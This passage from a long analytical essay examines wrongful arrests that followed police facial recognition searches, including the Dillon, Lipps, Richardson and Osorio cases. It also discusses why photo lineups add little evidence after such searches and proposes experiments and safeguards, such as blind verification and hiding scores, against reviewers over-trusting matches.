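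The manager had also said that she was busy during the incident and did not see or hear everything the suspect said to the girl. When another officer showed her the photographs more than two months later, she picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. Police never showed the photographs to the girl. In the warrant application, O'Connell reported the manager's choice and wrote that Dillon was the same man the sergeant had identified with facial recognition. O'Connell did not tell the judge that the manager knew the suspect as a regular, which was evidence that pointed away from Dillon.

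The judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024. A deputy from Dillon's own county arrested him on 26 August and told him, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." Dillon spent the night in jail and posted bond the next day. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest (the complaint gives 69).

Each agency has placed responsibility elsewhere. Jacksonville Beach police said they submit all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office and that the decision is that office's alone. Sheriff T.K. Waters, whose office ran the search, said that if an officer offered him a face match as probable cause, he would probably "kick you out of my office." The Pinellas sheriff's office said results are "never 'matches'" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to rely on one. After Dillon sued, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office declined to comment because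 of the litigation, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026).

The Jacksonville Beach policy already described results as "strictly investigative leads" and directed officers to act on the agency's "own identity determination and not solely" on the search. But it did not specify what that determination required, and the ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably think a photo lineup was enough. If any second step counts, officers can comply with a rule against relying "solely" on a match by taking a step that itself depends on the match.

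### Why a lineup adds little evidence

In a photo lineup, police show a witness a picture of the suspect among pictures of fillers, people the police know to be innocent. If the witness picks the suspect, this is normally evidence of guilt, because an innocent suspect should be no more likely than a filler to look like the culprit.

A face search breaks that assumption by selecting people who look like the culprit. If the search returns the wrong person, the witness sees a lookalike. Police usually choose fillers who resemble the suspect, so the fillers probably look less like the real culprit than the suspect does. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told The Washington Post that police may effectively "trick" a witness this way, even without realising it.

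A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Fitzgerald cites field studies in which witnesses picked a filler 24% of the time, or about 5% per filler if a lineup has five fillers and witnesses pick each equally often. The table uses 5% for an innocent suspect whom police found through a fingerprint, because a wrong fingerprint match has nothing to do with the person's face. The other rates in the table are invented.

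| How police found the suspect | Witness picks a guilty suspect | Witness picks an innocent suspect | Probability of guilt after a pick, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 50% | 5% | 91% |
| Face search | 50% | 40% | 56% |

After the fingerprint, a pick is ten times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if the suspect is innocent. After the face search, it is only 1.25 times as likely. A detective who gave both picks the same weight would be far too confident about the suspect from the face search.

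The problem is older than facial recognition. Fitzgerald points out that it also arises when police find a suspect through a composite sketch, or when a victim thinks they have seen the culprit in the street. A large facial recognition gallery probably makes it worse, because it is more likely to include someone else who looks very much like the culprit.

The ACLU goes further and argues that the manager's choice of Dillon "merely repeated" the match. That would be true of a witness who had seen only the CCTV footage. But a witness who spent time with the culprit may remember details that the probe did not capture, and so may be able to reject a lookalike. That witness's choice adds some evidence, though less than if police had found the suspect another way. Under draft guidance from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which the FBI founded, police should not rely on an eyewitness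 alone to corroborate a match. In more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests that the ACLU had counted by July 2026, a witness had picked the wrong person from a photo lineup after a face search.

Police can make a weak lineup worse by steering the witness. After an assault on a train platform near St. Louis, a detective ran a facial recognition search on a blurry image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. The software returned several possible matches, including Christopher Gatlin. The victim had a brain injury and told officers he remembered little. According to The Washington Post, the victim put Gatlin's picture on the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective then encouraged the victim to imagine the last two men in a stocking cap, and he picked Gatlin.

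Police wrote in the complaint only that Gatlin "has been identified". They did not mention the victim's hesitation or the detective's prompting before the victim made his final choice. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In February 2024, a judge watched an officer's recording of the lineup and immediately ruled out the identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

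### Angela Lipps and the search by a neighbouring department

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who use Clearview AI, ran a face search. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that their chief said the software had found a "potential suspect with similar features" to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. His department sent this result to Fargo police as intelligence.

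A Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph, and then sought a warrant. These photographs could show only whether Lipps looked like the thief. In a lawsuit filed in September 2026, Lipps alleges that she did not look like the woman in the video and that no bank witness had identified her.

The lawsuit also raises doubt about which image the software matched. Wendela writes in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing* that the match was connected to a fake identity card used in the thefts, not to a confirmed image of the thief, but earlier reports say police searched with surveillance footage. If police searched with the picture on the card, even a correct match might have led to the wrong person, because a fraudster may carry a card with someone else's face on it.

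Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota. Her bank records showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. Nobody seems to have checked those records until her defence lawyer asked for them.

News reports differ on whether she spent four, five or nearly six months in jail. US marshals arrested her on 14 July 2025, and she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail. *Fargo Police Defend AI-Linked Probe After Woman's Wrongful Jailing*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, dates her booking into the North Dakota jail to 30 October. She left that jail on 24 December, after a total of about 163 days, or a little over five months. "Four months" roughly describes her time in Tennessee, and "nearly six" overstates the total.

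Fargo police, who had requested the warrant, say nobody told them that Lipps was in custody until 5 December, almost five months after her arrest. According to Particle.news' summary, *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*, she had no substantive interview until 19 December.

Fargo's police chief, David Zibolski, at first defended the investigation, saying that prosecutors had found probable cause and that detectives had taken steps beyond the match. He also said that his own department "would not have allowed" the technology. On 24 March 2026, he acknowledged errors and said that Fargo would stop relying on West Fargo's Clearview results. Prosecutors dismissed the case without prejudice, so they could charge Lipps again.

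Particle.news' *Fargo Police Tighten Facial Recognition Use After Wrongful Jailing From AI Match* adds that detectives later sent the surveillance images to North Dakota's state intelligence centre, whose analysts returned other possible suspects. If this is right, two agencies examined evidence from the same crime and suggested different people. The centre may have used different software or a different photo gallery, so this would not prove institutional shift. But Fargo police could have learned of the disagreement by asking the centre before the arrest.

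According to *Arrested by AI*, the Post's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, police in Austin and San Francisco repeatedly asked neighbouring departments to run facial recognition searches for them to avoid local bans on the technology. Restricting one department's software may have little effect if its detectives can act on another department's results.

### Jalil Richardson and the second witness

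In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car from someone he met in a grocery store car park and then learned it was stolen. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran surveillance footage of the seller through facial recognition software. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* says the software flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. It is unclear whether investigators had seen the time cards before they sought his arrest.

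The only other step reported is a photo lineup, which investigators showed to both the buyer and his brother. The buyer had met the seller in person, so his choice deserved more weight than the restaurant manager's in Dillon's case. Showing the lineup to the brother as well would have helped less than it appears to, because a lookalike who misleads one witness may also mislead the other.

Police arrested Richardson in March 2026, according to the ACLU. He spent 86 days in jail, 33 in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May. Richardson says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

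The sheriff's office replied that facial recognition was "just one tool in a large toolbox" and that it was incorrect to assume the match had been the deciding factor. Investigators may have relied more on the witnesses, but the witnesses saw Richardson's photograph only because of the search. The year before, while discussing Dillon's case, Sheriff Waters had said there should be "a lot more" than a face match to make sure police had the right person.

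In 2015, eight years before the office searched for the man in the McDonald's, its detectives arrested Willie Lynch over a $50 crack cocaine deal. An analyst had sent officers his photograph and criminal history, although the algorithm had given the match a low level of confidence. Detectives later conceded that they had not received pictures of the other candidates. Lynch maintained that the match was wrong, but this has not been established. The case suggests that the office was already passing on a single name without the rest of the list.

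### The Kentucky ruling

In November 2026, a federal judge considered whether a detective could be personally liable for relying on a face match. The case involved the police department in Florence, Kentucky, where the Post had found four arrests made without corroboration.

In August 2024, a man with a fake Texas driving licence tried to cash a cheque at a Florence bank. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a clear picture from the bank's camera through facial recognition software, which linked it to a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and to a Facebook profile under another name. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, a Spanish-language account of the ruling, says that in the images filed with the court, Osorio and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair.

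Kilmer's sworn statement said that he had found the mugshot with investigative tools, compared it with the video and concluded that both showed the same man. It did not mention facial recognition. The judge in Dillon's case saw a match without the caveats, but the judge who issued this warrant did not know that there had been a face search, and so had no reason to ask about its limits.

Police in Florida arrested Osorio on 9 January 2025 and held him until 24 January. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) dates the arrest to 2024, probably through confusion with the incident at the bank. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

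The department's policy treated face matches as leads that could not establish probable cause without further investigation. Judge S. Chad Meredith found that this policy had put Kilmer on notice. He wrote that the US Constitution does not permit arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He compared unquestioning trust in the software to a detective choosing suspects with a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, though he accepted that the software was probably more reliable.

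Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, asked Judge Meredith to decide the case on the written claims alone. He also claimed qualified immunity, which protects US officials from personal liability unless they violated a clearly established right. Meredith refused both requests and let Osorio file an amended complaint. Because the case was at an early stage, the judge had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer could still win immunity if the evidence shows that he did more to check the match than Osorio claims.

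The decision leaves open how much corroboration is enough. In August 2025, a federal judge in Detroit had dismissed a lawsuit by Porcha Woodruff, whom police arrested for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. A face search had led police to put her photograph in a lineup, and the victim had picked her. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that the judge found the arrest troubling but said Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause.

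The two decisions are compatible because Woodruff's case included a witness and Osorio's apparently did not. They suggest that a lineup may protect an officer from liability even when it adds little evidence of guilt. Detroit now bars arrests based only on a face match and a lineup, but many agencies have no such rule.

### Why the known cases give no error rate

The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests in January 2025. By June 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 15. The July version of Dillon's complaint names 14 people, including him but not Osorio, so the number may have reached 16 by November.

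These counts use slightly different criteria. The Post included Jason Vernau, whom the software had correctly identified in a bank's video. The bank had mistakenly given police footage of Vernau cashing a genuine cheque instead of footage of the fraud. The ACLU counts arrests that followed incorrect matches and does not name him.

The rise from eight to 15 does not mean that wrongful arrests are becoming more common, because some of the newly counted arrests are old. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma arrested in June 2021, but her case did not become public until April 2026. Other wrongful arrests from the past few years could also still be unknown to the public.

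An error rate would require two numbers:

wrongful arrest rate = innocent people arrested after a face search ÷ all people arrested after a face search

No one knows how many arrests police have made after face searches or how many of those were wrongful. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) covers records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states over four years. The 15 known wrongful arrests did not all come from those investigations, so dividing 15 by 1,000 would not give a meaningful error rate. If police had made 100,000 arrests after face searches and only 15 were wrongful, the rate would be 0.015%. If they had made 2,000 and nine in ten wrongful arrests remained hidden, it would be 7.5%.

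Known cases are also unlikely to be typical of hidden ones. Dillon, Lipps, Richardson and Osorio all lived hundreds of miles from the crime, and work or bank records helped to clear three of them. An innocent person who lives nearby and was at home alone may be unable to prove it. Gatlin thought he had been with his family on the day of the assault, but police did not approach him until eight months later and he could not be sure. Others in his position may have pleaded guilty, and defendants who never learn about the search cannot identify it as the cause of their arrest.

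Seven of the eight people in the Post's count were Black. This is a serious warning sign, but without data on the race of everyone police searched for and arrested, the count can't show how much the software, the gallery and the officers' decisions each contributed to the disparity.

The cases also can't be used to rank agencies. The ACLU names three people arrested in Detroit, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the searches that led to the arrests of both Dillon and Richardson. These repeated cases may reflect looser practices, more searches, or more attention from lawyers and reporters.

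## Testing for institutional shift and reducing it

Wrongful arrests come to light too rarely and haphazardly to show which agencies misuse face matches. Researchers can find out sooner by running experiments in which they change one thing about what reviewers see and record what the reviewers decide.

### Randomised tests inside one agency

Ho and colleagues recommend A/B tests, which web companies use to compare two versions of a page. The agency randomly assigns each reviewer one version of the software's output. With enough decisions, a consistent difference between the two groups must come from the output, because random assignment spreads the hard cases and the weak reviewers across both.

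One of their tests randomly discloses or withholds that facial recognition selected a candidate. They would treat more willingness to declare a match after disclosure as evidence of over-trust, and less willingness as evidence of algorithm aversion.

However, a change in willingness may be sensible, depending on how often the candidates are right. Suppose disclosure makes reviewers accept 10 percentage points more of the right candidates and 10 points more of the wrong ones. Among 100 candidates, this adds nine correct matches and one wrong one if 90 are right, but one correct match and nine wrong ones if only 10 are right. A drop in willingness can also be reasonable, since reviewers who know the software selects lookalikes should be less impressed by a resemblance. The agency therefore needs cases with known answers. To detect selective crediting, it must also check whether disclosure has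 more effect when the reviewer already suspects the candidate.

Another test shuffles the similarity scores among the candidates. If reviewers' decisions do not follow the shuffled scores, the reviewers are ignoring them. Otherwise, the agency must compare the weight reviewers give the scores with the weight that real scores warrant. Suppose that in solved cases, the odds that a candidate is right double when the score rises from 85 to 95, but reviewers' estimates of those odds rise eightfold when a shuffled score rises by the same amount. Since 2³ = 8, their weight (*w*) is 3 instead of 1, which means they over-trust the scores. If their estimates rose eightfold for Black candidates but only twofold for white candidates, they would be crediting the scores selectively.

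Shuffling scores in a live case could lead police to pursue an innocent person who was randomly assigned a high score, so this test should use closed or staged cases. Ho and colleagues also suggest withholding scores for a random subset of images. That is safer because it gives nobody false information, though reviewers lose any help the real scores would have given.

Their remaining test reserves a random share of decisions for the agency's old procedure, without facial recognition. This measures whether the software and its users together do better than the old procedure, but it is less useful for finding out why. More wrong identifications with the software could be due to over-trust or to a weak algorithm. If both groups did equally well, reviewers might be ignoring good software, or the software might not help. An improvement only in cases where the software's result matched the detective's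 first suspicion would point to selective crediting. Detectives could also spoil the comparison by asking a neighbouring department to run a search in the reserved cases.

All three tests need a measure of who was right. Ho and colleagues warn against using arrests or convictions, because belief in the technology can influence both. Counting convictions would treat an innocent person's guilty plea as a success. If convictions rose after an agency adopted facial recognition, the software might be finding more culprits, or prosecutors and juries might be trusting it too much.

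Wrongful arrests would be a better measure, but they are probably too rare for most experiments. If one search in 1,000 led to a wrongful arrest, researchers would need about 47,000 searches in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that a safeguard had halved the rate. With only about 185 judgements per group, they would have the same chance of detecting a fall from 21% to 10.5% in the share of false pairs that reviewers accept. Both figures assume a 5% significance level and independent cases. This supports Ho and colleagues' advice to measure reviewers' immediate decisions, although improving those decisions does not guarantee fewer wrongful arrests.

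### Sending the same searches to several agencies

Tests inside one agency cannot isolate the effects of its management or budget, so measuring institutional shift directly would require sending the same searches, with known answers, to many agencies.

Researchers could start with volunteers whose identities they know, photograph them under both good and bad conditions, and include only some of them in the gallery. They could then run the test in three rounds.

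| What every agency receives | What the agency decides | What a difference between agencies would show |
|---|---|---|
| The same probe and candidate list | Whether any candidate is the right person | Their reviewers interpret the same output differently |
| The same probe, gallery and software | The threshold, the length of the list and the match | Their settings widen or narrow the gap |
| The same case file, including a match | Whether to drop the lead, investigate further or seek a warrant | They require different amounts of corroboration |

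The test searches should be mixed in with ordinary work, because reviewers may take more care when they know they are being tested. A coordinator in each agency would have to know which searches were tests and stop officers from acting on the results.

The number of agencies matters more than the number of searches. Reviewers in one agency share habits and instructions, so their decisions tend to resemble one another. To allow for this when comparing agency-wide rules, statisticians divide the number of searches by the design effect:

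design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of searches per agency and ρ measures how similar decisions within an agency are. If ρ is 0.05, 2,000 searches split between two agencies provide about as much information as 39 independent searches. The same 2,000 spread over 20 agencies provide about as much as 336. Comparing one strict force with one lenient force could therefore show that they differ, but it would provide little evidence that strictness was the reason.

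To find out which safeguards work, researchers could randomly choose which agencies adopt a safeguard first and which adopt it later. Police have accepted a similar arrangement before. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment that gave a crime-forecasting model's output to randomly chosen police districts. It found no statistically significant evidence that the forecasts reduced crime, which researchers could not have established by counting arrests in the districts with the model.

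### What Western Australia's figures leave out

Police forces publish operational counts more often than experiments. Western Australian police tested live facial recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* gives figures from an update during the trial, and Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final figures.

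| Figures | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of scans | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | About 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Final | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

Like London's police, the Western Australian force published its error rate as a share of scans and cited it as a sign of high accuracy. Neither force's rate measures how well officers judge alerts.

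Western Australia Police Force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) required a trained operator and an engagement officer to confirm every alert before anyone acted on it. Yet Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reports Commissioner Col Blanch as saying that all nine wrong alerts led officers to talk to the person and ask questions, though they arrested nobody. On his account, the two checks did not keep officers from approaching an innocent person in any of the nine cases.

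That may be unfair to the officers, since the force also describes the conversation as a way to verify the alert. The count of nine wrong alerts may also exclude those that officers dismissed on sight, if police learned that an alert was wrong only by speaking to the person. The force does not report how many alerts officers dismissed. Its published outcomes are 122 arrests, 146 registered sex offenders identified, 10 welfare checks and 9 wrong alerts, which add up to 287 of the 292 alerts. At least five alerts have no published outcome, and more do if some of those arrested were also registered sex offenders.

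The figures also omit people on the alert list who walked past without triggering an alert. Police cannot identify these misses later because the system deletes the data of everyone it does not match. They could estimate the number by adding volunteers to the list and having them walk past the cameras.

Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia argued that the true error rate would be known only once the courts had dealt with the 122 people arrested. If half were not convicted, he said, the rate would be 50%. But a court decides whether someone is guilty, not whether the system identified them correctly. Police could correctly identify a wanted man whom a court then acquits, so Rowlings's measure could greatly overstate the error rate.

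Police in Perth planned to use NEC's NeoFace M40, the same algorithm London's Metropolitan Police use, according to Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025). About 3.1% of the Australian alerts were wrong, compared with 0.5% in London in 2024–25. This difference does not prove institutional shift, because the forces may also differ in their cameras, alert-list photographs or ways of counting wrong alerts.

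Some British figures show more about how officers respond to alerts. Essex Police reported 61 alerts, one of them wrong, and 57 interventions, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*. At least four alerts did not lead to an intervention. The UK government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026) gives separate counts of wrong alerts, wrong interventions, correct alerts and correct interventions. Comparing wrong alerts with wrong interventions can reveal over-trust. The counts of correct alerts and interventions can reveal alerts that officers did not act on, although some of those people may have disappeared into the crowd. The early deployments it lists, at the port of Holyhead, produced too few alerts to measure either problem.

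Western Australia's police will evaluate their own trial. In their equality assessment, they promised to review deployments afterwards for over-reliance and automation bias, and publishing those reviews would fill much of the gap. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* doubts that an internal evaluation will be critical, because the police have already called the trial a success.

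Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li raised a similar concern after comparing live trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice. According to Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*, they found no clear evidence of operational benefits and feared that such tests would become "show trials" to legitimise the technology. A police force would be harder to accuse of this if it let outside researchers set the measures before a trial began.

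### Controlling what the reviewer sees

Agencies can try to reduce errors without waiting for a large experiment. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka recommend that agencies hide similarity scores and shuffle the candidate list to counter over-trust in the software's ranking. They tested neither measure, and the evidence for them is mixed. Fingerprint examiners favoured whichever print appeared first, but volunteers in the Towson experiment did not choose the candidate with the highest score more often. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, genuine scores helped people notice impostors.

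Shuffling also makes review slower, because the right person is no longer likely to be near the top. In a shuffled list of 200, a reviewer would look at about 100 faces on average before reaching the right one. Stewart and Kukucka cite research in which longer lists reduced accuracy, so an agency should shorten its lists before shuffling them.

A compromise is to have reviewers compare the faces and record a judgement before they see the score, then record any change afterwards. Stewart and Kukucka take this procedure from linear sequential unmasking, which forensic scientists use to control the order in which examiners receive information. The procedure lets reviewers benefit from a real score and leaves a record of how much it influenced them. If a reviewer moves from "probably different" to "certainly the same" after seeing a score of 93, a supervisor or defence lawyer can ask why. The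 delay does not guarantee a better final decision, because the reviewer can still defer to a wrong score.

Withholding biographical facts from reviewers addresses contextual bias, and may reduce selective crediting when those facts made the reviewer suspicious. The evidence is more direct than it is for scores, because randomly assigning a criminal record to a candidate more than doubled the chance that Towson volunteers would pick that candidate. But this evidence comes from one experiment with inattentive members of the public.

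The investigator needs some of those facts, such as an alibi, but the reviewer can compare photographs without them. An agency can therefore give the two tasks to different people, or withhold the record until the reviewer has decided.

Stewart and Kukucka also borrow ideas from eyewitness research. Reviewers would see candidates one at a time, with a reminder that the right person may be absent. Agencies could add people who cannot have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who died before it was committed. If a reviewer chose one of them, the agency would know the choice was wrong, which it cannot tell from an ordinary candidate list.

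These additions could also give an agency a running estimate of its error rate. Suppose each list contains five faces from the search and five known innocents who look equally like the probe. If reviewers pick a known innocent in 8% of searches, they probably also pick a wrong person from the other five in roughly 8%. Finding innocents who look similar enough would be difficult, and the estimate would be too low if reviewers could easily reject the ones chosen.

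### Second reviewers and training

A second reviewer can catch the first reviewer's mistake, but only by forming an independent opinion. In the Maryland experiment, labels from a person influenced volunteers about as much as labels from a computer did. Stewart and Kukucka therefore recommend blind verification, in which a qualified colleague repeats the comparison without knowing the first result.

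Removing the first reviewer's name and conclusion does not make verification blind if the agency sends only positive matches, because the second reviewer still knows that the first one said "match". The agency would also have to send some candidates whom the first reviewer rejected, which would uncover some of the missed matches that never lead to a complaint.

Western Australia's two-person check does not appear to be blind, because both people see the system's conclusion in the alert. Even a blind check misses lookalikes that fool both people, and it loses correct matches if both must agree. The agency therefore needs a rule for disagreements. Sending disagreements to a third reviewer would lose fewer correct matches than automatically rejecting them.

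Selecting people who do well on face-matching tests addresses a different error, failing to tell two strangers apart. The evidence for selection is better than the evidence for training, whose benefits Stewart and Kukucka describe as small and inconsistent. They also cite a 2023 US Government Accountability Office report, which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

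A skilled reviewer may still be biased. Stewart and Kukucka see little reason to think that training or experience makes people immune, since bias often affects people without their awareness. Hiring excellent reviewers therefore doesn't remove the risk of biasing them by showing them each candidate's arrest record.

### Averaging people's judgements with the algorithm's

If a reviewer can overrule the software, the result depends on whether that reviewer trusts it too much or too little. Instead, the reviewer and the algorithm can rate each pair of photos separately, and the agency can average the ratings. The reviewer doesn't see the algorithm's rating, so they can't be swayed by it or dismiss it.

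Phillips and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with ratings from earlier experiments. In the main experiment, 73 people had each rated 84 pairs of faces on a five-point scale, with 30 seconds for each pair. The researchers converted the algorithm's similarity scores to the same scale and averaged them with each person's ratings. They also tried a selective method, which used the average only if the person's accuracy was close enough to the algorithm's, and otherwise used the algorithm alone. They repeated the analysis with 184 people, 20 harder pairs and a different algorithm.

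Accuracy in the table is again the chance of rating a true pair above a false one.

| Method | 73 people, 84 pairs | 184 people, 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| Everyone averaged with the algorithm | 96.2% | 94.4% |
| Selective averaging | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| Random pairs of people | 94.6% | 87.4% |
| Best arrangement of people into pairs | 97.3% | 96.1% |

In the main experiment, selective averaging reduced the chance of ranking a pair wrongly from 5.3% to 3.1%. Averaging with everyone also helped overall, but 18 of the 73 combinations were less accurate than the algorithm alone. With the harder pairs, including everyone gave a worse average result than leaving people out. An agency that automatically gives every officer's judgment equal weight could therefore lose the benefit of a good algorithm.

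The gains may be somewhat overstated, because Phillips and colleagues found the best cut-off for each experiment by trying different values on the same data they used to measure the improvement. The best cut-off was 9.2 percentage points in the main experiment and 18.8 in the other, so an agency would have to set its own on one group of test cases and check it on another.

This is also harder to apply to a police search. Every face on a candidate list is there because the algorithm gave it a high score, so adding that score again may do little to separate the right person from the lookalikes. A second algorithm's scores might be more independent, but the study did not test candidate lists. Its main experiment also used an algorithm from 2015. As algorithms improve, fewer people will be close enough to them in ability to make the likeness scores more accurate.

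### Rules in Detroit and the European Union

These measures don't control what a detective does with a match. Detroit set rules for that in 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit over his wrongful arrest. According to Eurasia Review, the settlement bars police from basing a lineup only on a facial recognition lead, and from seeking an arrest warrant based only on the lead and the resulting lineup. Detectives must document independent, reliable evidence and get a supervisor's review.

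This is stricter than a rule against relying "solely" on a match, which let Jacksonville Beach officers treat a lineup as corroboration. Eurasia Review suggests that any agency can test a case by removing the algorithm's suggested name from the file and seeing what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime. According to Robert Dillon's lawyers, no such evidence would have remained in his case, because the lineup itself came from the search.

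The settlement should make detectives in Detroit more consistent with one another. But it may increase institutional shift until other cities adopt similar rules, because the same match can now justify an arrest elsewhere but not in Detroit. Uniformity is a poor goal by itself, since agencies could also achieve it by all arresting people on a match alone.

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for many organisations. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. For remote biometric identification, which includes searching for an unknown person by face, it also bars anyone from acting on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it.

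The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Two countries could therefore give police different duties for the same match. The article also does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's conclusion, so an agency might comply without getting an independent opinion.

These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for this category. Article 5 of the Act separately restricts live identification by police in public places. It also bars decisions with adverse legal effects based only on the output of an authorised live system, according to Eurasia Review.

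Counting wrongful arrests is a slow way to judge such reforms. Kimberlee Williams's arrest in 2021 did not become public until 2026, so a few years without a reported wrongful arrest in Detroit would not prove that the settlement had worked. Police could learn more by counting how many leads detectives drop for lack of independent evidence and how many warrant requests supervisors refuse, then checking what later inquiries show about those suspects. If supervisors never refused a request, detectives might be following the rule perfectly, or supervisors might be approving requests regardless of the evidence. Outsiders would need to read a sample of the files to tell which.

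### Whether rules can prevent misuse

The main objection to all this is that many police already have good rules and break them, as The Washington Post's review of arrests showed. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* concludes from the Post's findings that the technology's safety depends on trusting police to use it ethically. If police can't be trusted to do so, another written warning will achieve little.

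Some safeguards depend less on trust. Software can hide the score until the reviewer records a judgement, and a court can reject a warrant application that does not disclose the facial recognition search or list independent evidence. A detective can still lie or work around these safeguards, but that takes more effort and leaves more evidence than ignoring a sentence at the bottom of a report.

A ban would prevent more wrongful arrests if police obeyed it, but it would also give up correct leads. According to Eurasia Review, Britain's Home Office linked live facial recognition to 962 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in the year to September 2025. Western Australia's police also used facial recognition to locate 10 people for welfare checks. These figures don't show how many of these people police would have found anyway, or whether every arrest was justified. The test that reserves some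 decisions for the old procedure could help answer the first question, so supporters of the technology have good reason to want it.

Police can also evade bans, as the requests to neighbouring departments in Austin and San Francisco show. But bans are at least easier to audit, because an investigator only has to establish that a search took place, not whether someone judged it properly. An agency that will not log its searches or let outsiders test its reviewers gives up the main advantage of regulation over a ban.

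Better procedures also do not resolve the objection to mass surveillance. Sarah Schwartz of Australia's Human Rights Law Centre questioned whether scanning more than a million people was proportionate in a democracy, a concern that would remain even if all 292 alerts had been correct.
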